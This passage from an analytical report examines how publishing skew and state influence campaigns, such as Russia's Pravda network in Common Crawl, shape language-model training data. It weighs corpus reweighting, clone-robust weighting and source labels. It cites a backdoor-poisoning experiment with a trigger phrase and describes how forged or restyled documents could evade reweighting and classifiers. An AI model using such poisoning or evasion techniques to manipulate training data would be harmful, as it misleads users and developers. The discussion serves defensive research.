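This is good evidence that the sites reach some chatbots through search, but weak evidence that they changed an answer, because nobody reported what Perplexity would have replied without them. The only evidence for an effect through training is that Drop Site also found the sites in Common Crawl from early 2026, which shows that the text was available but not that any model was trained on it.

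Israel has paid at least one other firm for similar work. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* cites a $900,000 invoice to a company called Piro, which also files its articles with the Justice Department.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts as independent news. It has published millions of articles with the help of AI tools. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, concludes that the network almost certainly exists to influence language models.

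The audit found 37 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The sites help crawlers by providing a sitemap, a directory of every page. Even so, 40,000 pages is a small number for an archive that adds roughly two billion each month.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorised them. Its memorisation test resembled the one that Waight and colleagues used on Chinese state text, but needed a base model. The largest suitable model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, learned from text up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed. The researchers tried other state-linked text instead, with mixed results:

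| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article with a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a Chinese network | Pages without their text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

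Common Crawl's crawler couldn't read the Glassbridge articles because their text appears only after a browser runs a program on the page, and the crawler doesn't run such programs. It could read the press releases on the same sites because they were ordinary text.

Repetition probably explains part of the difference between the two Russian sources, since Llama's training data could have included the RT article many times but each of the 10,000 pages perhaps only once. A page may therefore have been in the training data even if the model can't recite it. A model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence may still call the article's claim false when asked about it.

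DFRLab nevertheless warns that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. It cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a rare trigger phrase appeared. No other text in the corpus gave that phrase a different meaning, but articles about the war in Ukraine compete with millions of others, so the 250 figure doesn't apply to a campaign to change how a model describes the war.

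### Training or live search?

People who find a Pravda claim in a chatbot's answer disagree about how it got there. Some think the model learned it in training. Others blame a "data void", a question on which a search tool finds few reliable pages and so returns whatever else it finds, including propaganda.

Judging by the dates, answers given up to 2025 more likely drew on these pages through search than through training. A model trained on Common Crawl data from before November 2024 could have learned from only a handful of the English pages, although companies' own crawlers may have collected more. Training also can't explain an answer about something that happened the week before.

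The most detailed evidence on search comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a policy advocacy institute that campaigns against the influence of Russia, China and Iran. In October and November 2025, its researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking for sources each time. A third of the questions were neutral, and the rest leaned towards one side or the other. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the responses.

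FDD's experts chose which outlets to count as state-aligned, and the figure depends heavily on their decision to include Al Jazeera, which the models cited for 52% of the questions. Readers who consider it a government-funded news organisation rather than a state-aligned one would get a much lower figure. Citing an article also doesn't mean endorsing it. FDD notes that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to, and an answer about Russia's stated reasons for the invasion might reasonably cite a Russian agency.

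Pravda and the Russian state agency TASS appeared in the sources for 20% of the neutral questions on Ukraine, or about four of only 20. In one case, Claude cited Pravda for the latest casualty figures, though no Pravda page appeared in the first 100 Google results for the same question.

This example probably involves search, because old training data can't contain the latest figures. Many outlets report casualties, so a simple data void doesn't explain it, but blocked access may be part of the reason. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, which found that 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions. A chatbot can therefore find few sources on a subject that many outlets cover.

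FDD also repeated questions through the programming interface (API) and found Pravda at only about a fifth of the rate in the ordinary chat window. The institute could not explain the gap. If the underlying models were the same, the difference must have come from the search tools and instructions around them, which again suggests that training was not the main source. But the companies updated their products during the study, and FDD didn't ask the questions with search switched off, which would have been the most direct test.

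None of this rules out an effect on later models. The Pravda pages in Common Crawl date mostly from 2025, so researchers would have to look for any effect in models trained on data from that year or later.

### Cost, openness, accuracy and evidence

| Campaign | Known cost | Openness | Accuracy of the text | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | Volunteers' time | Public edit histories | Sourced, but chosen to give animal welfare more prominence | Small models predict similar text better after training on the edits |
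| Coupled-welfare corpus | Hours of computing per model, plus the work of preparing it | Named researchers describe their method | Based on real papers, chosen to support a lesson | Fewer harmful choices in the researchers' own tests |
| Clock Tower X | Up to $46.5 million, much of it for advertising | Registered, with a notice on every site | One-sided, with disputed claims | Two search services cited the sites |
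| Pravda network | Unknown | Poses as independent news | Repeats state propaganda, including false claims | Chatbots cite it in search, and its pages are in Common Crawl |

The clearest change in behaviour came from the coupled-welfare corpus, which cost little to use but required direct access to a model's training. The only demonstrated effect of the most expensive campaign is that search services sometimes link to its pages. No one has shown that either government campaign or the Wikipedia volunteers changed a model's values through pretraining.

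Disclosure to a regulator also does little to inform someone who reads a chatbot's answer. Parscale's firm follows American law by labelling its pages, yet two services repeated the pages' content without the label. Training would separate the content from the label even more thoroughly, because a model can learn an argument from many pages without linking it to the notice at the bottom of each.

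False text from a known source is the easiest to filter out. A developer can block the Pravda network's addresses and lose nothing of value. It can't do the same with a well-sourced paragraph on a Wikipedia page it wants to keep, and it would have no obvious reason to remove a true statement about caged hens. Wikipedia edits can also reach people without being used in training. In FDD's study, the models cited Wikipedia for 80% of the questions, more than any other source, so a volunteer's edit could appear in a chatbot's answer as soon as its search tool fetched the new version of the page.

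## How a corpus could be reweighted, and what goes wrong

Polling companies already correct for groups that answer too seldom. If a fifth of adults are under 30 but only a tenth of a poll's respondents are, the pollster counts each young person's answers twice and everyone else's slightly less than once. Applied to text, every document from a group gets the weight

w = b / q,

which is 1/R, so a group with three times its baseline share of the text gets a weight of one third.

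In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested reweighting on the people who label training data. They simulated pools of annotators who judged whether posts were offensive or hateful. Unrepresentative pools barely changed the trained model's accuracy, but they made its probabilities less reliable. Copying the labels of under-represented annotators until the pool matched the population corrected the problem.

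### From 2% to 20%

Suppose that tenants' associations wrote 200 of 10,000 documents about rent control, or 2%, and a developer wants to raise them to 20%. Their documents get a weight of 0.20 / 0.02 = 10, and all the others get 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82. Statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted documents that would give an equally precise estimate. Here Σw is 10,000 and Σw² is 200 × 10² + 9,800 × 0.816² = 26,531, so n_eff is about 3,770. The weights have cost more than 60% of the sample's precision.

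Giving 200 documents from tenant associations a weight of ten means training the language model on each of them ten times. These documents then make up a fifth of the training text on rent control, but the corpus contains no more information about what tenants think. If one association wrote half of the documents, it alone supplies 10% of that text.

The developer could instead repeat the associations' documents only four times and discard other text until their share reached 20%. This would remove 6,600 of the other 9,800 documents and reduce the effective sample size further, to 2,500.

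Survey weights also assume that the people who answered resemble the members of their group who didn't. That assumption is doubtful even for polls and much more doubtful for web pages. A weight of ten also multiplies any difference between those who answered and those who didn't by ten.

### How often text stays useful

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with up to 2 billion parameters on repeated text and calculated how much fresh text would have reduced prediction error by the same amount. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes in short training runs (up to 20 tokens per parameter) and about ten in long ones (300 tokens per parameter).

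Those figures come from repeating an entire corpus, and repeating only part of it does less damage. When half of the training text came from a subset shown eight times, a 1.2-billion-parameter model's error on new web text rose by 0.022 bits per byte. When the subset was shown twice, the error rose by at most 0.004 at any model size. The timing of the repeats can matter far more. Showing each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the error by up to 0.46.

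Small groups have the least text to repeat, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that the number of useful passes grows with the amount of distinct text. Larger models also benefit from fewer passes over a fixed amount of text. On the same billion tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model kept improving for about 15 passes and their 2-billion-parameter model for about four. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the penalty for repeating text grows faster than the number of repeats.

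An older rule of thumb assumes that each reading is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, so that k readings of n documents are worth

n(1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = n(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

fresh ones. If δ were 0.8, ten readings of the 200 tenants' documents would be worth about 890 documents rather than 2,000. The experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) went worse than this rule predicts, because too many repeats of one kind of text made the error rise instead of level off.

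All these studies measure how well a model predicts text, and none tests whether training on the same text a tenth time shifts the model's stance as much as the first time did.

### What developers reweight for now

Developers routinely reweight their corpora, but they do so to improve performance. *DoReMi* (2023) describes an algorithm that gives more weight to the kinds of text on which a small model's error most exceeds that of a reference model. The algorithm has no target mix. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3's mix. The method minimises average error on 52 tests of ability and, unlike the six earlier methods the paper compares, limits repetition. If a source has N tokens and makes up a share p of a training run of T tokens, the model reads it pT / N times.

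Neither method uses information about who wrote the text, but a developer could adapt either one by fixing each group's share at b and using the algorithm to set the mix of topics within each group. Olmix requires about 3(m + 1) small training runs for m categories of text. Crossing 24 topics with six kinds of publisher would give 144 categories and require about 435 runs of a 30-million-parameter model, a modest expense for a large developer.

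Researchers have already reweighted training data to improve representation, though of languages. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes raising each of seven scarce languages to 1% of the training examples, which required a weight of about 4 for Hindi, 28 for Telugu and 1,000 for Maori. Results improved for the scarce languages and fell slightly for the common ones.

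Nobody appears to have published an experiment that reweights a pretraining corpus by viewpoint or type of publisher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists reweighting as future work. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes extra pretraining on documents that express a target set of values, with fewer documents that express the opposite, but only if less resource-intensive methods fail.

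The closest experiment is by Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They fine-tuned copies of two models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles, then had the models debate simulated users. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by a chatbot from the AI company xAI. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points less often than right-leaning users' after training on Grokipedia. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia.

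This is good evidence that swapping one reference work for another can change whose arguments a model accepts. But Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the whole source after pretraining, so their result doesn't predict the effect of raising a group's share of the corpus from 2% to 20%.

### Removing copies and capping sources

Some corrections, such as deduplication, don't require a baseline. If a corpus holds 500 copies of a press release and 100 different articles on the same issue, removing the extra copies cuts the release's share of those documents from 83% to 1%. Deduplication works less well on text like the state scripts in CulturaX, because the rest of the text on each page differs.

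A developer can also cap the number of tokens from any one website. A cap would reduce the amount of patent text in C4, but it would give a newspaper with a thousand journalists the same limit as a blog with one author. It is also easy to avoid by publishing on several websites. Clock Tower X, which has 11, could contribute up to 11 times the limit for one site.

### Clones

Election theorists know this problem well. A voting method is independent of clones if running many similar alternatives has no effect on the result (Schulze 2018, *The Schulze Method of Voting*). *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) illustrates how common methods fail this test in opposite directions. Under plurality voting, if 62 voters prefer candidate A and 38 prefer B, A wins. If a second candidate just like A joins and the 62 votes split 34 to 28, B wins. Under the Borda count, which awards points for each place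 in a voter's ranking, clones can help. If a copy of B joins the original two candidates and every voter ranks it just below B, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. A gets 2 points from each of 62 voters, for a total of 124. B gets 1 point from each of those voters and 2 from each of the other 38, and wins with 138.

Giving every organisation equal weight in a corpus also lets an organisation gain weight by splitting into clones. If four organisations write about rent control, each gets 25% of the weight. If one of them splits into five, there are eight organisations, and the five offshoots together get 62.5%.

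Clone-robust weighting makes similar items share their weight. In the simplest version, the developer sorts documents into classes of near-copies and gives each document

weight = 1 / (number of classes × number of documents in its class).

If a corpus contains five versions of a campaign leaflet, one ministry report, one academic paper and one landlord's blog post, grouping the leaflet versions together gives four classes. Each class gets 25% of the weight, so each version of the leaflet gets 5%. Adding another hundred versions would not change the weights of the other three documents.

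The difficulty is deciding what counts as a near-copy, especially now that AI can cheaply produce a thousand paraphrases. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid choosing a single cut-off. They calculate the weights at every cut-off up to a limit and average them. Say the limit is 1, a campaign's variants are all 0.2 apart, and a ministry's only document is more than 1 away from each of them. At cut-offs below 0.2, all the documents count separately. Above 0.2, the variants form one class. With k variants, the campaign's share is therefore

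0.2 × k / (k + 1) + 0.8 × 1/2.

| Campaign's variants | Share if every document counts equally | Clone-robust share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 20 | 95% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 60% |

The campaign can't exceed 60%, however much it writes, unless its documents become less alike. If they were 0.6 apart, the limit would be 80%.

Clone-robust weighting also reduces the weight of independent sources that agree. Berriaud and colleagues simulated a news feed in which an attacker posted 20 variants of one message and six independent users posted similar views of their own. The method cut the attacker's share from nearly half to about that of a few ordinary posts, but it also reduced the six users' share. In a corpus, fifty laboratories that reach the same result and describe it in their field's standard terms would look like one laboratory that published fifty times. A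 developer would need evidence from outside the text, such as separate funding or data, to distinguish the two cases.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every pair of documents. That would be impractical for the 9.7 billion web pages in the Dolma 3 pool, so a developer would have to apply it one issue at a time or approximate it.

### Weighting late, or adding text

Applying weights only in midtraining avoids much of the repetition. Suppose one token in 20,000 concerns rent control. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would then include 295 million on the subject, and a group that wrote 2% of them would have contributed 5.9 million. The 100 billion midtraining tokens would include 5 million on rent control. The developer could give the group a 20% share of those with 1 million tokens, about a sixth of its text, and the model would train on that text only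 one more time. Chai and Xiong estimate that training on text a second time is nearly as good as training on new text.

Later training can still undo the correction. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data expressed significantly stronger stances than its earlier training text on five of eight policy issues. A developer who balanced only the earlier text would leave those stances in place.

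Adding documents written for the purpose can have a larger effect than removing text, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment on AI behaviour. They report that average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by about 4 percentage points when the added documents were included throughout training and by 2 when they were added late, though some of this could be chance. For a disputed policy, someone also has to decide what the new documents should argue. A machine-written "tenant's view" is a guess about what tenants think, and repeating it in thousands of documents doesn't make it more accurate.

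### Labelling text with its source

Source labels identify where each document came from without removing anyone's text from the corpus. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that puts the website's address at the start of each document for the first 90% of training, then omits it for the last 10% so that the model also works without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinary one while using 33% less data. Users could also steer it by putting an address before a question. Its accuracy on common-sense questions was 7.3 percentage points higher with the address of a trivia site than with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

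Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether labels help a model keep different places apart. They trained models on English-language news with and without each article's web address, country and continent. Then they asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country in the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them. The web address supplied most of the benefit. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) likewise reports that web addresses speed up training, while labels for topic and quality don't.

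Labels only partly correct publishing skew, because they help the model learn what each kind of author would say but don't change how much each group wrote. In the congestion-charge example, a user could ask for the transport ministry's view and get it, but someone who just asked whether the charge was a good idea would still get an answer dominated by the campaigners' views.

Labels also have drawbacks. In tests on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, and users' questions are often short. Models can also judge a text by its label. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that swapping the names of left- and right-leaning news outlets noticeably changed which stories models chose. Adding a source's name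 to its text might therefore reduce its influence if a model has learned to distrust that source.

### Wrong labels and missing voices

Weights magnify labelling errors. In the audit example where governments wrote 0.9% of the corpus, only 13% of the documents that the classifier marks as official are official. If a developer raised the marked documents to 20% of the training text, less than 3% of the training text would be official and more than 17% would be marked text by other people. The correction formula from that example gives the right total for each group, but it doesn't show which documents are mislabelled.

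Labels for political leaning are also unreliable. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) combined 12 datasets and concluded that it is hard to train a classifier that works on unfamiliar topics and kinds of text. Information about the publisher can also skew a classifier's labels. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a language model changed a video's label to conservative when given its source, the conservative outlet Newsmax, although nothing in the title suggested a leaning.

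For a group that published nothing, q is zero, so no weight exists. A group with very little text can be given a weight, but the text may represent it badly. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 12 open corpora and found African American Language in as few as 0.007% of documents. Many of those documents didn't resemble its speakers' natural writing or reinforced stereotypes, and some were song lyrics. Upweighting them would train a model more heavily on these misrepresentations. Interviews with members of the group, or transcripts of public meetings where they spoke, would be better sources, though collecting them takes far more work than adjusting a weight.

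### When the favoured source is wrong

A weight applies to everything in a document, including its facts. Suppose university researchers give the correct size of a fish stock in 90% of their documents and fishing businesses do so in 60% of theirs. If researchers wrote 80% of the documents and businesses wrote the rest, 84% of all the documents give the correct figure. Weighting the businesses' documents up to half of the corpus lowers this to 75%.

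A developer could reweight only text about what should be done, and not text about what is true, but the two are hard to separate. A trade association's argument against a fishing quota usually includes its own estimate of the fish stock, so training a model on the argument ten times also trains it on the estimate ten times.

### How publishers would adapt

Under w = b / q, a group can't raise its total share by writing more, since its weight falls as its output grows. But its members can still gain share from one another by publishing more. If one organisation writes 90% of a group's text and the group's share is 20%, that organisation gets 18% of the corpus. The other members would have to publish more to increase their 2%.

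Publishers can also change the style of their text. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed a widely used quality filter's decision on about 7% of them. Similar rewriting could cause a classifier that sorts publishers by their prose to mislabel them. For example, a company could write like a university. A campaign could write like many unconnected citizens with different arguments, which would also defeat clone-robust weighting.

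Forged documents have the most influence when they imitate the groups with the highest weights. In the rent-control example, 200 forged documents added to the original 10,000 would make up 2% of the unweighted text. If they passed as the work of tenants' associations, they would make up half of that group's 20% share, or 10% of the weighted text. The states and powerful institutions that Waight and colleagues warn about could use a published set of weights to choose which group to imitate. The best defence is to check the publishers in heavily weighted groups by hand. Those groups have little text, so a few people could do it for any one issue.

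## Whether reweighting is defensible

A developer that can reweight a corpus still has to decide what to aim for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every document about a proposed tax on sugary drinks takes a side. Health charities wrote 40% of the text and support the tax in 95% of it. Nutrition researchers wrote 20% and support it in 75%, drinks companies wrote 25% and support it in 4%, and everyone else wrote 15% and supports it in 40%. Overall, 60% of the text favours the tax. Suppose also that 40% of the public favours it, but only 20% of people who buy sugary drinks every day do.

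| Baseline | Text in favour of the tax | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The text as published | 60% | People who write more may count for more |
| Population | 40% | Everyone's view counts equally |
| People affected | 20% | Those who would pay should count most |
| Expertise | 75% | Those who study the subject should count most |
| Equal space for each side | 50% | Each position deserves the same attention, however many people hold it |

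The documents are the same in every row. Anyone who can guess the results in advance can pick the baseline that gives the answer they already want, so people who disagree about the tax can easily end up having the same argument about weights.

Giving each side equal space is hard to call neutral, because the result depends on how one counts the sides. If the options are no tax, a small tax and a large tax, two-thirds of the text would favour a tax. On a question with two sides, equal space would also give half of the text to a claim even if almost no informed person believes it.

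### Leaving the mix alone

One position is that developers shouldn't weight text by publisher or viewpoint at all. The web's mix of voices came from millions of separate decisions to write, and a developer that changes the mix replaces those decisions with its own opinion of who deserves to be heard. If that opinion is wrong, the mistake affects every user of the model.

Supporters of reweighting usually reply that developers already change the mix of training text. The Olmo team built a crawler for academic PDFs, and C4's list of banned words removed legislative debates on same-sex marriage. Opponents can answer that choosing text for its usefulness differs from choosing it for its viewpoint, just as limiting noise at protests differs from banning one side's protests.

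Ceron and colleagues provide some evidence for this answer. The pretraining and midtraining corpora they compared were filtered differently but leaned in the same direction on all eight policy issues. They conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's broad political orientation. Curation can still change the strength of a stance, which differed about twofold between corpora on free-market economics. Since all the corpora consist mainly of English text that was easy to collect, the comparison can't show what a crawl that started from the websites of parliaments or trade unions would have produced.

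The argument for leaving the mix alone therefore supports a rule against selecting text by viewpoint, but it doesn't show that the existing mix is free of developers' choices.

### Matching the population

How much people publish depends on their time, money and safety, and none of these is a reason to give their values more weight. The university janitors in Schradie's study had views about their working conditions but were afraid to post them. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, quotes an expert who says that "large training data represents who is in power." The argument is that if everyone will use chatbots, everyone should have an equal part in shaping them.

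But many people hold no view on most issues. Suppose 24% of the public wants the drinks tax, 36% opposes it and 40% has no opinion. Among people with an opinion, 40% are in favour, so a developer could make the text about the tax 40% in favour and 60% against. That treats people with no opinion as if they had split like everyone else. The alternative is to reserve 40% of the text for people who have never thought about the tax and so have written nothing about it. Matching the population makes more sense for broad values, such as how far a government should go to protect people's health, than for the details of a policy.

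Developers would also have to choose which population to match. About a sixth of the world's people live in China. A developer that wanted to give them an equal voice would give more weight to text from China, but much of that text on political subjects is official wording or has passed a censor, so part of the extra weight would go to their government instead. This objection is more serious than the lack of opinions, because the correction would strengthen an institution that keeps people from being heard.

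### Weighting by knowledge

People who ask a chatbot a factual question usually want the right answer, whether or not it is common. Academics and advocates may write more about a subject because they know or care more about it. On this view, some of the publishing skew is useful, and removing it would make models worse.

An 18th-century result by the mathematician Condorcet supports listening to many informed writers. If each of 101 writers has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The result depends heavily on independence. If the judgements of n writers have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

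n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent writers. With a correlation of just 0.2, the 101 writers are worth about five, and their majority is right only about two-thirds of the time. Researchers who trained in the same departments or rely on the same dataset tend to make the same mistakes, and so do charities that copy one another's briefings. A developer that wanted to weight by knowledge would have to count separate lines of evidence rather than documents.

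A strong incentive to publish is also different from expertise. A charity with paid writers may publish ten times as much as the epidemiologist whose study it cites. A drinks company may know better than anyone how sales respond to prices, and have good reason to keep that to itself. Giving the company's text more weight because of its expertise would amplify text that leaves out much of what the company knows.

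Expertise is also limited by subject. Nutrition researchers can estimate how many cases of diabetes a tax would prevent, but they can't determine from that estimate whether making a poor family's shopping more expensive is fair. Giving more weight to people who know more is therefore easier to justify for the estimate than for the decision whether to impose the tax.

### Removing only fakes and copies

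A more modest proposal would correct only duplication and deception, so the developer wouldn't need to decide how much of the corpus each group deserves. Supporters and opponents of the tax can agree that a thousand copies of a press release should count once, and that a drinks company shouldn't pose as a thousand worried parents.

Filtering out copied and deceptive text would leave most publishing skew in place. The filter would keep original articles that a campaign pays people to write under its own name, because they are neither copied nor deceptive. It also wouldn't correct for censorship, which keeps critical text from appearing and so leaves nothing to remove.

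The proposal also depends on defining deception narrowly, as publishing under a false identity. A developer can check for that by looking at who registered and funded a website. If deception also includes false content, somebody has to decide what is true. A Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists "dissemination of false and harmful information" among the risks that developers must filter out of training data. If the government decides what is false, such a rule can remove honest criticism along with lies.

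### Disclosing the mix

Ceron and colleagues want the composition of training corpora to be "documented and legible" so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its data, but they would not require developers to balance the corpora. They think complete political neutrality is impossible, and note that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism, which might violate constitutions or human rights. They also suggest that lawmakers could require developers to explain particular choices of training text.

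Developers can disclose the sources of their training text without ranking groups. Disclosure would also help people who hold any of the other positions, since outsiders can't calculate the publishing skew of a secret corpus. However, few users could act on it. A hospital choosing between two models might compare their sources, but someone who asks a chatbot about the drinks tax won't look up who wrote the training text, and will get the same answer as before.

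Developers also have a reason to resist publishing a full list of their sources, because it would give potential plaintiffs evidence. Washington points out that people who sue over copyright often have to prove that a model's training data included their work, which is harder when the company keeps the data secret.

### Correcting in post-training

Developers could instead leave the corpus as it is and teach the pretrained model to answer even-handedly. A model that has learned from campaign leaflets, court rulings and propaganda can explain all of them to users. Post-training data is also far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so people can inspect a larger share of it, and they can revise it without training a new base model. Colville similarly argues in *China Chatbot 15* that varied sources make a model sharper, which gives Chinese developers one reason to tolerate some forbidden text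 in training.

Post-training can fail to remove an earlier preference, however, and current chatbots are not reliably even-handed. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), describes a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments. If the two companies' corpora are broadly similar, which outsiders can't check, the gap suggests that post-training makes a large difference. A one-sided answer isn't always a fault, though, because the evidence on some questions is one-sided.

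This approach also requires choosing a baseline, because somebody has to decide which questions should get two sides and what those sides are. If a dozen employees write the guidelines for the example answers, the baseline depends on their judgement rather than on the weights given to the training text.

### Is a state owed a share?

Suppose a government that won 45% of the vote raises the state pension age from 65 to 67. Its ministers defend the new law in speeches, and it secretly pays for articles by invented pensioners who welcome the change. How much of the training text on pensions should come from the government depends on whether it is considered as the winner of 45% of the vote, the maker of the law, a public advocate for the law, or the source of the fake articles.

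Official text should have all the weight on questions about what a government's rule is, because the government sets the rule. If it has raised the pension age from 65 to 67, the correct answer is 67, even if pages giving the old age outnumber newer ones a hundred to one. Washington describes this problem in unemployment law, where a model may repeat an outdated version because it appears more often. The same applies to the vaccination ages that Waight and colleagues studied, since models often gave the American age in countries that recommend another.

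A government represents the people who voted for it. On whether raising the pension age was right, that would justify giving its view at most 45% of the weight, with the rest going to other parties. Even 45% is generous, because many of its voters may have chosen it for other reasons. An unelected government has no such claim, although its citizens do.

A government that promotes a law by posting as invented pensioners has no claim to have those posts counted in the training data. The invented pensioners don't represent any real ones, and the government has already argued for the law under its own name.

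These roles are harder to separate when the authority is in dispute. Colville tested a model that a Californian company had built on DeepSeek and apparently retrained to reduce its bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. The model still stated as fact that "Taiwan has been Chinese territory since ancient times." This is one side's claim in an argument about who governs Taiwan, worded as if it were law or history. Giving official text all the weight works only where people agree on whose law applies.

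Elected governments' arguments may be outnumbered online, especially in English. But a ministry that keeps most of its writing secret can publish more of it, while a worker who fears dismissal can't safely publish more. The ministry therefore has a weaker case for reweighting the training text in its favor.

### Who would set the weights

The main practical objection to reweighting is that an interest group could capture the process. In the earlier rent-control example, tenants' associations would have to write about twelve times as many documents to reach 20% of the text. Whoever controls the weights can get the same result by changing a number, and can do so on every other issue, which would give that person or committee more influence than any other interest group.

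Other groups would then compete to influence the committee. If Olson is right about collective action, drinks companies and health charities would send staff to every meeting, while people who buy lemonade would stay at home. A committee set up to correct for unequal publishing could end up listening mainly to the groups that publish most.

Governments and at least one company owner already try to shape what models learn or say.

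### China's rules and official corpora

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "Socialist Core Values" and train on data from "lawful sources", according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Under the national standard on training data, in force since November 2025, a developer must check a random sample of a source, such as a website, before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must leave out the whole source.

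That category includes pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also "harming the national image". If 6% of a newspaper's articles criticised the government in ways that fell under this heading, the standard would exclude the whole newspaper, including its football reports and recipes, in effect giving it a weight of zero.

Developers must also filter the text they collect. The suggested inspection includes a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must pass. Developers that use text from outside mainland China must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard gives no ratio. The standard's English translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

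Official bodies supply text as well as restricting it. Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Basic AI Corpus* records that a committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association announced a first batch of basic Chinese training text in December 2023. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes an official dataset that developers could download from the internet regulator's site after registering. Fifty billion tokens is less than 1% of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining, but would fill half of a midtraining stage as large as Olmo 3's. Cowhig's *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (2026) reports that the series had reached version 4.0 by September 2026.

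State media now offer their archives too. People's Daily's *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* (2026) reports that the newspaper's online arm launched a platform that supplies text and data-processing tools to media organisations. Its partners belong to an alliance for a "mainstream values corpus" and include a state telecoms company and a speech-technology firm. A separate product, which helps officials draft documents, uses the newspaper's own corpus of mainstream values. These efforts may be small. *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), a study of Chinese local governments, says the country's shared public corpora are at an early, exploratory stage.

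These measures can sound much like a well-meant correction. Colville notes that the 2023 rules call for training data with more "objectivity" and "diversity", and argues that in Chinese law the Party decides what is objective. In its 2024 paper on its V2 model, DeepSeek describes filtering out "contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures" to avoid bias. According to Colville, the paper's only example is American culture. A developer elsewhere could describe removing government propaganda in almost the same words, so readers can learn little about whose views a filter removes from its stated aim of reducing bias.

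### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

The US government has set conditions on the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply it. Models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into their output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

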